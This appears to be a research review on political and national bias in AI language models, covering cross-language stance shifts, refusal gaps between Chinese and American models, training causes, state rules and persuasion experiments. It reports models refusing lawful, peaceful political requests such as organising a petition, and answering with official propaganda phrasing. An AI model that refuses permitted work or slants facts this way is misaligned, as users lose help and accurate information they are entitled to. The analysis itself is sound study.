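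The researchers then changed the questions in four ways: adding an argument for the other side, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question and translating it. In 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue, or 55 percent, the model kept its original stance through all four changes. Grok 3 mini changed its stance on five issues and the much weaker Mistral 7B on 19. Even GPT-5 reversed its answer that demands for democracy had driven the Arab Spring when given a short counterargument.

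Seven of the issues were disputes between countries with different languages, and the researchers asked the models about these in both languages. The models changed sides when the language changed in 18 of 49 cases (36.7 percent). For example, GPT-4o mini backed Greece on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Türkiye when asked in Turkish. Alali and colleagues conclude that models tend to support the side whose language the user writes in. The effect is real, but in most cases the model did not switch sides.

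DeepSeek was the only model to defend China's treatment of minorities, its conduct in Xinjiang and its claims in the South China Sea. It still supported China on Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands under all four changes, but its stance on Xinjiang shifted under two of them.

### Home leaders and flattering falsehoods

In March 2025, Chang, Weener and colleagues (*Do language models favor their home countries?*, 2025) asked four models to rate six world leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Whether the models appeared to favour their home countries depended on the comparison. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did, and higher still when asked in Chinese. But it rated France's Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and when asked in English about six countries and regions, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. The French model, Mistral,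 did not favour Macron more than the other models did, and all four models, including the American GPT-4o and Grok, rated Donald Trump negatively.

The researchers then tested whether a model's opinion of a leader affects how much it agrees with misinformation about them. They instructed DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold an opinion of a leader, rated from 1 to 5, and asked how far the models agreed with false or unsupported statements. One flattering statement was that Vladimir Putin knelt before Xi in Moscow, and a damaging one was that the Chinese army had put Xi under house arrest. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more both models agreed with flattering statements. A less favourable opinion usually made them agree more with damaging ones, but this effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, and in DeepSeek it was close to zero for Xi and Macron.

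This is a plausible way for a value judgement to turn into a factual error. However, the researchers assigned the opinions and used only one flattering and one damaging statement per leader. The experiment shows that a model playing an admirer accepts more flattering statements, but not that DeepSeek's own higher rating of Xi leads it to accept false claims about him.

### When a disagreement could be about facts or values

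Alali and colleagues asked AI models whether China was violating human rights in Xinjiang. Eight models answered yes, while DeepSeek called China's measures "lawful and necessary" and the allegations "unfounded".

This could be a disagreement about facts or about values. Someone who denies that the state held large numbers of people without trial is disputing a fact, while someone who accepts that it did but considers this justified to prevent terrorism is disagreeing about values. DeepSeek's answer does both, since it denies the facts by using the word "unfounded" and defends the policy by calling it "necessary". Scoring the answer as "pro-China" doesn't distinguish the factual claim from the value judgement.

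A tester could separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts by giving every model the same facts. For example, the tester could describe an unnamed government that detains members of a religious minority without trial to prevent extremism, and ask whether this is acceptable. If the Chinese and American models both answer no, their disagreement over Xinjiang must come from different factual claims or from an exception for China, rather than from a general difference in values.

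*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested how models respond to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in different places. Four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those set in a fictional place. Moonshot AI's Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China. A general norm against political organising would have produced similar refusal rates everywhere, so most of the gap seems to reflect special treatment of China.

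American models made a smaller exception, refusing 23 percent of requests about China and almost none of the others. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models including GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. They refused requests about China and Russia most often and complied most with those about the United States and France. Western developers may have trained their models to be careful about repressive countries, or the models may have learned from their training text that these topics are sensitive.

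### What models treat as harmful

For safety work, agreement between models about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm matters more than agreement about political figures such as Macron. The most direct comparison comes from *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark for models used in education. It includes 250 requests that a model should refuse under the benchmark's rules. Some concern what the researchers call universal harms (privacy violations, illegal activity and dangerous instructions). Others break norms specific to China on state governance, "core values", ethnicity and religion.

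Three of the four general-purpose Chinese models refused 95 to 99 percent of these requests, and the fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused 61 percent. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused 40 to 50 percent. The Chinese models also refused more of the requests involving universal harms, but the gap between the two groups was 28.9 percentage points larger for the China-specific requests (95 percent confidence interval 18.8 to 38.5). Much of the Chinese models' apparent lead in "safety" therefore reflects compliance with Chinese political rules, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

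Refusing more often doesn't necessarily make a model safer. On a separate set of harmful requests, where a good teacher would steer the student towards something constructive, GPT-5.4 scored 100 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 98 percent, about the same as the Chinese models. The order changed again on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5.4 and Doubao resisted all of them, Claude resisted 90 percent, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 54 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43 percent.

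*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* reports a less certain result from a related test. The researchers matched 58 harmful political requests, about rigging an election or staging a coup, for example, with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But when the researchers reassigned the national labels among the eight models in every possible way, about a quarter of the assignments produced a difference at least that large, and the original difference disappeared when they excluded GPT-4o and Gemini.

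The two results are compatible if the models disagree about which politics is harmful. American developers also have reason to make their models refuse to help with a coup, but not to make them refuse questions that offend China's "core values". The clearest difference is over collective action. In the experiment with lawful requests, Chinese models refused 24 percent of requests to express support for a government and 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of it. They refused anti-government requests more often, and again refused requests to organise more than requests to express a view. An American tester might see helping with a peaceful rally as ordinary assistance, while a Chinese developer might treat it as a risk to public order even if the rally supports the government.

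Tests in English can miss part of this difference. The Chinese models gave evasive or heavily qualified answers, without openly refusing, to 2 percent of the political requests in English and 23 percent in Chinese. A count of open refusals misses these answers, which in Chinese often directed the user to official channels. This caution does not seem to extend to every sensitive topic in Chinese. *PowerBench* (2026) tested requests that would shift power between people or groups but did not concern Chinese politics, and 22 models refused them about as often in Chinese as on average across eight languages.

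There is less evidence on individual physical harms. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that models declined about 95 percent of requests about violent crime and 91 percent of those about suicide and self-harm, but only 47 percent of those for specialised advice. These figures are pooled across models, so they do not compare countries and they hide differences between models. For example, versions of Claude Opus 4.6 declined only half of the requests about weapons of mass harm but all of those in several other severe categories. Each model gave about 200 answers across 14 categories, so the figure for one model in one category is based on only a few answers.

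ELBench combines dangerous instructions with privacy and other illegal activity, so it can't show whether Chinese and American models refuse the same requests about weapons or cyberattacks. If a joint test covered only physical safety, the two sides would still have to decide when a model should refuse and when it should give a safe, partial answer.

### Judgements that models share

The strongest evidence against a national split in models' values comes from *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models the World Values Survey and an established questionnaire on moral foundations, then compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Writing the questions in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese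 person, reduced this tendency only slightly.

Buyl and colleagues avoided questionnaires because they are an unnatural way to use a chatbot. The two studies are still compatible. A Chinese model can share an American model's answers about fairness or family and still describe a Hong Kong dissident more harshly. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) fits this explanation, since DeepSeek's moral ratings differed most from those of Western models on Chinese-language scenarios about institutions, including corruption and governance.

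Chinese models do not always favour China over the United States. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compared four models' rankings of countries against a baseline meant to be free of bias. The Chinese model Qwen3 placed the United States above its baseline rank in six of seven topic categories, and all four models tended to place China below its baseline rank.

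In Alali and colleagues' results, all nine models took the same side on 11 of the 24 issues, not the eight given in the summary. All the models supported equal rights for women, considered the sponsorship system for migrant workers in the Gulf abusive, and judged Ukraine to be in the right in its war with Russia. They also agreed that American foreign policy is imperialist, so their shared views are not always favourable to the United States.

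Jiang and colleagues found a similar overlap in judgements about teaching. They gave ten models 500 multiple-choice questions about classroom situations, with answers chosen by experts. All ten models picked the same option on at least 193 questions, and on 53 of these they differed from the experts. In one case about a child being bullied, the experts chose the reply that told the class that standing by is itself wrong. Every model, Chinese and American, chose a gentler reply that invited the students to consider how others felt.

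## What causes the differences and whether they last

Premise 2 is that national training causes the differences between models, so the differences will last. The evidence supports only part of this. The developer's country and the language of the question both affect a model's answers. Developers seem to create most of the country effect in post-training. Much of the language effect seems to come from training text, which developers in different countries largely share. People who ask in different languages would therefore get somewhat different answers even if they all used the same model.

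### Separating origin from language

The origin effect is the part of a difference in answers that is associated with the developer's country, and the language effect is the part associated with the language of the question. Comparing a Chinese model answering in Chinese with an American one answering in English cannot separate the two effects. In this invented example, answers are scored from -1 (completely unfavourable to China) to +1 (completely favourable).

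| Invented scores | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Language effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western model | -0.4 | -0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chinese model | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.5 |
| Origin effect | 0.5 | 0.7 | |

The model's origin shifts answers by an average of 0.6, and the language of the question shifts them by an average of 0.4. Someone in Washington who asks the Western model in English and someone in Beijing who asks the Chinese model in Chinese get answers 1.0 apart, the sum of the two averages.

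The origin effect is also 0.2 larger in Chinese than in English, a difference statisticians call an interaction. A tester who asks only in English would report an effect of 0.5, and one who asks only in Chinese would report 0.7.

Real models can show a more extreme interaction between origin and language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* found signs of Chinese propaganda in 29 of DeepSeek-R1's 1,200 answers in Traditional Chinese, compared with 19 for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In English the counts were 1 and 2, so a test in English alone would have shown no origin effect.

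Origin and language are also hard to separate because a developer's location affects which languages a model learns. Buyl and colleagues note that YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so it may reflect Russian texts more strongly than Claude, which supports many more languages. Asking both models the same question in Russian does not remove that difference in their training.

### Four models and sixty issues

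In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) measured both effects in real models. They grouped about 13,400 American and Chinese news articles by subject and chose 60 issues, from gun violence in the United States to Xi Jinping's approach to governance. They inserted each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to a boss or an outline for a report. Using three framings and two languages, they produced 36,000 prompts for each of four models: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the answers on a five-step scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a separate label for refusals. They chose Gemini because it agreed best with human labels on 500 answers.

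Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the mix of stances differs between two groups of answers, with zero meaning the mixes are the same. It averaged 0.0663 for language and 0.0559 for origin, so the effect of language was about a fifth larger. Language effects tended to be larger on issues concerning China, and origin effects on issues concerning the United States.

The scores below are the published results on the same scale as the invented example. Each score is the share of favourable answers minus the share of critical ones on China-related issues, averaged over each country's two models.

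| China-related issues | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Language effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American models | -0.25 | +0.01 | 0.26 |
| Chinese models | -0.16 | +0.26 | 0.42 |
| Origin effect | 0.09 | 0.24 | |

Here the average language effect (0.34) is twice the average origin effect (0.17), and the origin effect is much larger when the prompts are in Chinese. On US-related issues, the average origin effect, calculated the same way, is 0.21. Asking in Chinese made the American models slightly more favourable and the Chinese models slightly less so, so the two language effects almost cancelled out. These scores measure support for the issue in the prompt, which isn't always support for the country. For example, one of the China-related issues is the National Basketball Association's stance on protesters in Hong Kong.

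Pan and Xu found the opposite order for refusals. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much larger. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different behaviour. A developer can train a model to refuse a topic in every language, while the tone of an answer may depend more on the training text in that language.

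The balance can also differ between versions of a model. *Cross-Model Audit*, part of a website on which Waight and colleagues repeat their tests with newer models, rates nine models in Chinese and English. It compares pairs of answers for how favourable they are to a country, then uses the wins and losses to calculate a rating for each combination of model and language, much as in chess. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most pro-China model in both languages. According to *Model Audit*, its odds of giving the more favourable answer are about 40 times those of the average model.

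DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most pro-China model, has only a small language effect. Judges preferred its Chinese answers about China to its English ones 59 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Its English answers already called China's political system "whole-process people's democracy", an official phrase, so a test that only compared languages would have made the model look nearly neutral.

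### The same model in different languages

Chupilkin (2026) tested many more languages in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages, how much they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. All three models are American, so their developers' country cannot explain the differences between languages. He calculated a score from -100 to 100 by subtracting average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones.

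The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The average score was -70 in Ukrainian, -54 in Swedish, -45 in Russian and -43 in Mandarin. Countries whose languages produced relatively pro-Russian scores also tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (-0.71 across 41 donors).

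Chupilkin suggests that propaganda from both sides entered the training text in different languages, but he did not trace this. Poor language skills could also explain some of the pattern. If models give less definite answers in languages they know poorly, their scores in those languages will move towards zero and look more pro-Russian. The score closest to zero, -27, was in Sango, which people speak in the Central African Republic. That country has the most pro-Russian score, -38, but the figure apparently averages Sango with French, which implies a French score of about -49, close to the average across countries of -48. Poor language skills are much less likely to explain the results in Russian and Mandarin, which have plenty of text online.

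Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in how models describe governments. They chose 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Hungary, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. They asked GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions in English and in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the one in English. The pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it does not simply reflect a more polite tone in some languages.

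The researchers first ran this test on older models. One of them, Messing, reports that the current generation shows a strong negative correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The new test leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent. DeepSeek's result therefore covers only about two-thirds of the questions, and the missing third probably includes many of the most sensitive ones.

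### Training text or post-training?

A correlation with press freedom doesn't show that state media caused the favourable answers. To test this directly, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an American open-weight model trained on little Chinese text, and pre-trained it further on Chinese documents. They used news articles scripted by the Chinese government for one version, other state-controlled news on similar topics for another, and general Chinese web pages for a third. They then post-trained every version on the same English instructions.

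After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of documents had a similar but weaker effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country". The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and Korean, whose writing overlaps with Chinese.

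Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a different conclusion by comparing three Western and four Chinese open-weight models before and after post-training. The models read about invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also reversed the order of the countries and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like a preference.

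The researchers measured favour towards China in log-odds, where zero is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored -0.15 before post-training and +2.91 afterwards, or about 18 to 1. It also favoured Zhaodong, an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, over another invented country, Bretherland. All three Western models became less favourable to China after post-training, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. The exception was Yi, from 01.AI.

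Qwen was the only one of the seven to end up clearly pro-China. The Chinese models from Baichuan and Zhipu finished close to neutral. If post-training moved models at random, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in eight. Two of the seven comparisons are doubtful, because Mistral's original model almost never chose either option and Zhipu's may already have had some post-training. Qwen's result also depended on the format, since it chose China about as often as the other country when it could explain its reasoning first. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang.

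A different method gives some support to the post-training explanation. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained the original Qwen2.5 to reproduce the internal activity of the post-trained version on harmless text. The two versions then matched on other topics but still differed sharply on politically sensitive questions about China. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such difference. This suggests that the difference came from Qwen's post-training, but not that Alibaba intended it.

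These findings appear to conflict with Waight and colleagues' experiment, in which extra pre-training was enough to shift a model's answers. One possible reason is that Waight and colleagues added the state media at the end of pre-training, and models tend to retain what they learned last. The questions may also matter, because Waight and colleagues asked about China's leaders and political system, which Chinese state media discuss constantly, while Bladon and Bent asked about an invented border incident, which those media never mention. Bladon and Bent also accept that a model could have a bias before post-training that their forced-choice questions failed to reveal.

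Bladon and Bent's own results suggest that training text matters too. Before post-training, all seven models favoured China more in Chinese than in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction only about one time in 64. But the shifts are small, and may be partly due to the style of the Chinese translations, which imitated Xinhua, China's state news agency.

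The most plausible way to reconcile these findings is that training text gives models from every country a bias that varies with the language used, and each developer then strengthens, weakens or reverses that bias in post-training. This would explain why GPT and Claude favour China more in Chinese, and why models from different Chinese companies can differ so much. It is an inference, because no company has published enough about its training to confirm it.

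### National rules on what models may say

Government rules give developers a reason to keep national differences in post-training. China's Interim Measures of 2023 go furthest. As Pan and Xu explain, Article 4 bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms "the nation's image". Article 21 makes violations punishable under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

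The authorities were still enforcing the Measures when Pan and Xu wrote in February 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025. The regulator later reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another company, 360, had improved its blocking of politically sensitive content. The government therefore influences both the training text and the filters.

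The timing of the Measures is some evidence that they changed how models behave. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused 10 percent of the questions they asked in Chinese. The three later Chinese models refused between 32 and 60 percent, while non-Chinese models changed little over the same period. But a single early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

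The law does not fully determine how a Chinese model answers, since companies under the same rules produce quite different models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* suggests that some companies may refuse more than the law requires because they risk punishment if their model gives a forbidden answer. China's 2025 security standard now restricts which questions a service may refuse. Companies may respond by replacing refusals with official wording, which would fit Ozerov's results for most recent Chinese models.

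The American rules on government purchasing are much narrower. They come from "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, which gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its main example of an ideology to avoid. The White House issued guidance to agencies on applying it that December. If a company sells the same model to agencies and the public, the order could affect the answers everyone gets. The order targets judgements that developers build in deliberately, so it does little about biases that models pick up from training text in other languages.

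Governments can also keep foreign models out. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Russia plans to restrict foreign models. Such restrictions make it harder for people to compare a domestic model with a foreign one and notice what the domestic one leaves out, though they don't change how any model answers.

### What makes models more alike

Models from two countries can share a bias that neither government asked for. *PowerBench* gave 12 American and 12 Chinese models requests that would shift power between a user and another party, and varied the nationalities of both. The researchers expected each model's bias to depend on its developer's country, but found no sign that it did. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help weaken people on the American side than on the Chinese side. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and the study tested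 these requests only in English.

Such similarities probably arise because developers in different countries train on much of the same web text. That text includes state media, so sharing it makes models more alike but not neutral. American models can complete some distinctive phrases from Chinese state media word for word or nearly so. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of 118 million state media articles, shows that the problem is worse in languages with little text online. State media make up as much as 17.8 percent of the web text in Uyghur, so a model from any country may rely heavily on them when answering in it.

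This influence continues after training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that a model's answers in different languages differ more when the model draws on state media aimed at foreign audiences.

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, can also make models more alike. US officials have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. This could help explain the American-like values that Haslett and colleagues found in Chinese models, but so could training on the same English text. Distillation needn't remove political differences. A Chinese company could copy an American model's answers about chemistry and programming, then train its own model to answer differently about Taiwan. Conversely, a European company that distils a Chinese model could copy its refusals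 along with its skills.

Open-weight models offer a more direct way to reduce differences, because anyone with enough computing power can retrain them, as Hirundo and Interpretic AI did with Qwen. But a model that no longer refuses a question may still answer it with official wording. Labels such as "uncensored" can also be unreliable. In Pan and Xu's tests, a version of Llama 2 with that label refused 2.8 percent of questions in Chinese, more than any other non-Chinese model. Retraining also doesn't change the answers people get from the original developer's app.

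### Whether the differences are fading

Language effects show little sign of disappearing as models improve. Messing reports that every current model in the new tests still describes Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Newer models also reproduce phrases from Chinese state media much more often than older ones, probably because larger models memorise more of their training text. The supply of such text may grow too. Waight and colleagues point out that state media are usually free to read, while independent newspapers increasingly charge readers or sue AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

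Developers could reduce the language effect, for example by translating every question into one language before answering it or by training a model to give consistent answers across languages. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide the influence of state media without removing it, because the answers could be equally biased in every language.

The origin effect is harder to predict because it depends on decisions that a company can change with each new model. DeepSeek may have made such a change. When Lim and Röttger asked DeepSeek-V3 to write about China-related issues in English, 34 percent of its texts were critical and 16 percent were favourable. The newer V4 Pro gives strongly pro-China answers in English. The two tests used different questions, so they can't show exactly how much DeepSeek's models changed, but they give no reason to expect national differences to shrink on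 their own.

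## Whether differences between models change what people believe

Conversations with AI models can change what people think, at least for a while. But researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that measured people's beliefs after they used a censored or nationally slanted model. Premise 3, that people and officials take up the models' answers and so share fewer facts, depends on four things that researchers have mostly studied separately. People in different countries must use different models and ask them about contested matters. The answers must change people's beliefs, and other sources must fail to change those beliefs back.

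### Which models people use

DeepSeek had an estimated 89 percent of the market in China in 2025, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Its share was low in North America and Europe, while usage in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft attributes this pattern mostly to practical factors. The chatbot is free, Huawei and other companies promote it in Africa, and American services face restrictions in several of the countries where its share is highest. Microsoft estimates AI use from data that its own software collects, so the figures are rough.

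Overall AI use is also growing quickly in some of these countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that the share of people using AI rose by 27.6 percent in Belarus and 24.6 percent in Russia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026.

These figures show that people don't always use a model from their own country, since many Russians use a Chinese one. Russia's government wants to change this. *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes a law in force since September 2026 that offers developers of large models state support and possibly protected markets. In return, developers must meet requirements on Russian ownership, keep data in Russia and conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Only four companies, Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS, lead the development of such models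 in Russia. The government considered banning foreign models but dropped the idea, according to the Izvestia article *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (Кодачигов, 2026). It also hopes to export its approach, according to *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (Atlantic Council, 2026).

Elsewhere, Chinese models seem to reach developers more than the general public. IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), which summarises an East Asia Forum article, reports that downloads of DeepSeek's app fell from an estimated 171 million in 2025 to 35 million in the first half of 2026, and that consumers outside China overwhelmingly choose American models. *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives figures from OpenRouter, a platform that connects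 developers to many models. Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) there in one week of August 2026, compared with 9.17 trillion for American models.

Token counts are a poor measure of how much a model influences beliefs, since a coding agent can use millions of tokens without anyone reading a sentence about Taiwan. But companies can build public chatbots on Chinese models, so some people probably get answers from Qwen or DeepSeek without knowing it.

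### How often people ask about contested matters

Few people use chatbots for news, but the number is growing. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of people said they used a chatbot for news in a typical week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent called it their main source. Weekly use was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Press Gazette reports that use for news reached 14 percent in South Korea and 12 percent in Greece but did not rise in the United States or Britain. Earlier editions of the survey left out mainland China and Russia, and there seem to be no comparable figures for either country.

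How often people use chatbots for news is only a rough guide to how often they ask about contested matters. It overstates this because much news is about sport, weather or the economy, but it also misses people who get a political slant without asking for it. In Lim and Röttger's study, models favoured one side even in ordinary letters and outlines. A third of the people who use chatbots for news use them partly to translate it into their preferred language, and a chatbot can change "Taiwan's government" to "the Taiwan authorities" without the reader noticing.

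Another third ask chatbots whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low and the choice of model could matter a great deal. In Hong Kong, an American model's advice about which newspapers to trust may help a person get around local restrictions, while a Chinese model's advice may reinforce them.

### Whether the answers change beliefs

In the largest experiments, researchers instruct a model to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.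 A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 responded. Among them, AI had originally moved opinions by 12.9 points more than the control conversation, but the difference had fallen to 1.9 points by the follow-up. Human persuaders, who included world champion debaters, had moved opinions by 7.3 points, of which 0.4 remained, too little to distinguish from zero. Part of the fading happens early. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

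AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims per AI conversation. When they limited the AI to writing at human length and speed, the number fell to about 12 and the AI did no better than the best-coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). These are only correlations, but they suggest that people would not reliably notice when a slanted model gave them false history.

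Chinese models can persuade people too. The Star's *Studies* (2025) describes election experiments that used DeepSeek alongside American models. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants according to Scientific American, conversations with the models moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 election. In Canada and Poland, conversations moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points, and about one in ten participants changed how they intended to vote. Because DeepSeek was following the researchers' instructions, the results show that it can persuade people but don't measure the effect of its own political slant.

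Conversations with AI can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour, so a model that changes people's opinions of a country may not change how they act.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use than in these experiments. Someone who asks DeepSeek when the Korean War began usually gets one answer, not a long argument from a model instructed to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a single message it had written. The difference was 2.94 points, which implies about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message, and even the message was written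 to persuade.

Some Chinese models fail most often by refusing to answer. A refusal contains no claims, so it cannot persuade anyone in the way that Hackenburg and colleagues describe. It may leave users ignorant, or make them curious enough to look elsewhere. Pan and Xu, as quoted by Euronews, wrote only that censorship "may shape" users' access to information, and none of the persuasion experiments measured what people fail to learn.

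The overall effect could be small. By a rough calculation, if 10 percent of a country's people each had one conversation as persuasive as those studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, average opinion would move by about 1.3 points at first, and 0.2 points of that shift would remain after several months. Weekly use of a slanted model might keep renewing the effect, but nobody seems to have tested this over a long period.

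### A Chinese label and Chinese content

People might discount what a rival country's model tells them. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested this in *The persuasive power of large language models* by having 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds. They told some participants it was "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and others that it was "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued against the participant's opinion on either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

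Participants' opinions moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side, and labelling the chatbot "Chinese" made no significant difference. Participants trusted the intentions of the "Chinese" chatbot less at the start, but considered it just as competent and accepted its arguments about as readily. The evidence that the label did not matter was weaker for surveillance, the political topic, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The study also had no comparison group that went without a persuasive conversation, so part of the 10-point shift may come from people giving less extreme answers the second time.

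Liu and colleagues conclude that labelling a model's origin may offer little protection against foreign influence. But their participants never saw anything a Chinese developer had shaped. A reader might accept a Chinese chatbot's argument about social media and still reject the same chatbot's claim that nobody died in Beijing in 1989.

Research on older media comes closer to testing the effect of the content itself. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) cites a study in 19 countries in which watching CGTN, China's international state television channel, shifted attitudes towards China. It also cites evidence that the people such material would sway most are the least likely to watch it. That protection may be weaker for chatbots, because people choose DeepSeek for being free and writing good code, and may only later ask it about Xinjiang.

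Researchers could test the effect of slanted models directly by randomly assigning people to use a Chinese or an American model for several weeks, then comparing their beliefs about disputed events. Two studies have each used half of this design. *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao, 2026) gave people in Taiwan an incentive to engage with the China Times, a Beijing-backed media group, during the 2020 election campaign. *DeliberationBench* (2026) asked participants to discuss public policy with a model that had not been instructed to persuade them. The test would have to include questions about facts as well as opinions, because refusals and omissions matter too.

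### Whether other sources undo the effect

In countries with a free press, people who get news from chatbots usually have other sources. The Reuters Institute found that 18 percent of the heaviest news consumers use chatbots for news, compared with 7 percent of people who follow the news once a day. Across 27 markets, 9 percent of people used chatbots for news and 4 percent said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so nearly half of users say they check, though people may exaggerate such habits. Only 20 percent of the public trusts news from chatbots, but 44 percent of users do. Research by Jillian Fisher, described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, suggests that people who know more about AI models are harder for the models to persuade.

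In China, newspapers and television rarely contradict domestic models on sensitive subjects. These models may therefore sustain false beliefs, but they may add little to what users have already heard. A slanted model could change beliefs most in countries where it is popular and people still have access to competing accounts, because it could affect which account they believe. Parts of Africa may fit this description, but there is no evidence yet on what people there ask DeepSeek about politics.

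### Asmolov's argument about fact-checking

People can correct a false belief only if they trust something that contradicts it. In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) worries that national models will weaken this kind of correction. Governments and political camps already run their own fact-checkers. Russia's state-backed "War on Fakes" project endorses claims that fit the official account of the war in Ukraine and dismisses others as manipulation. Russia also sponsors an international body, the Global Fact-Checking Network.

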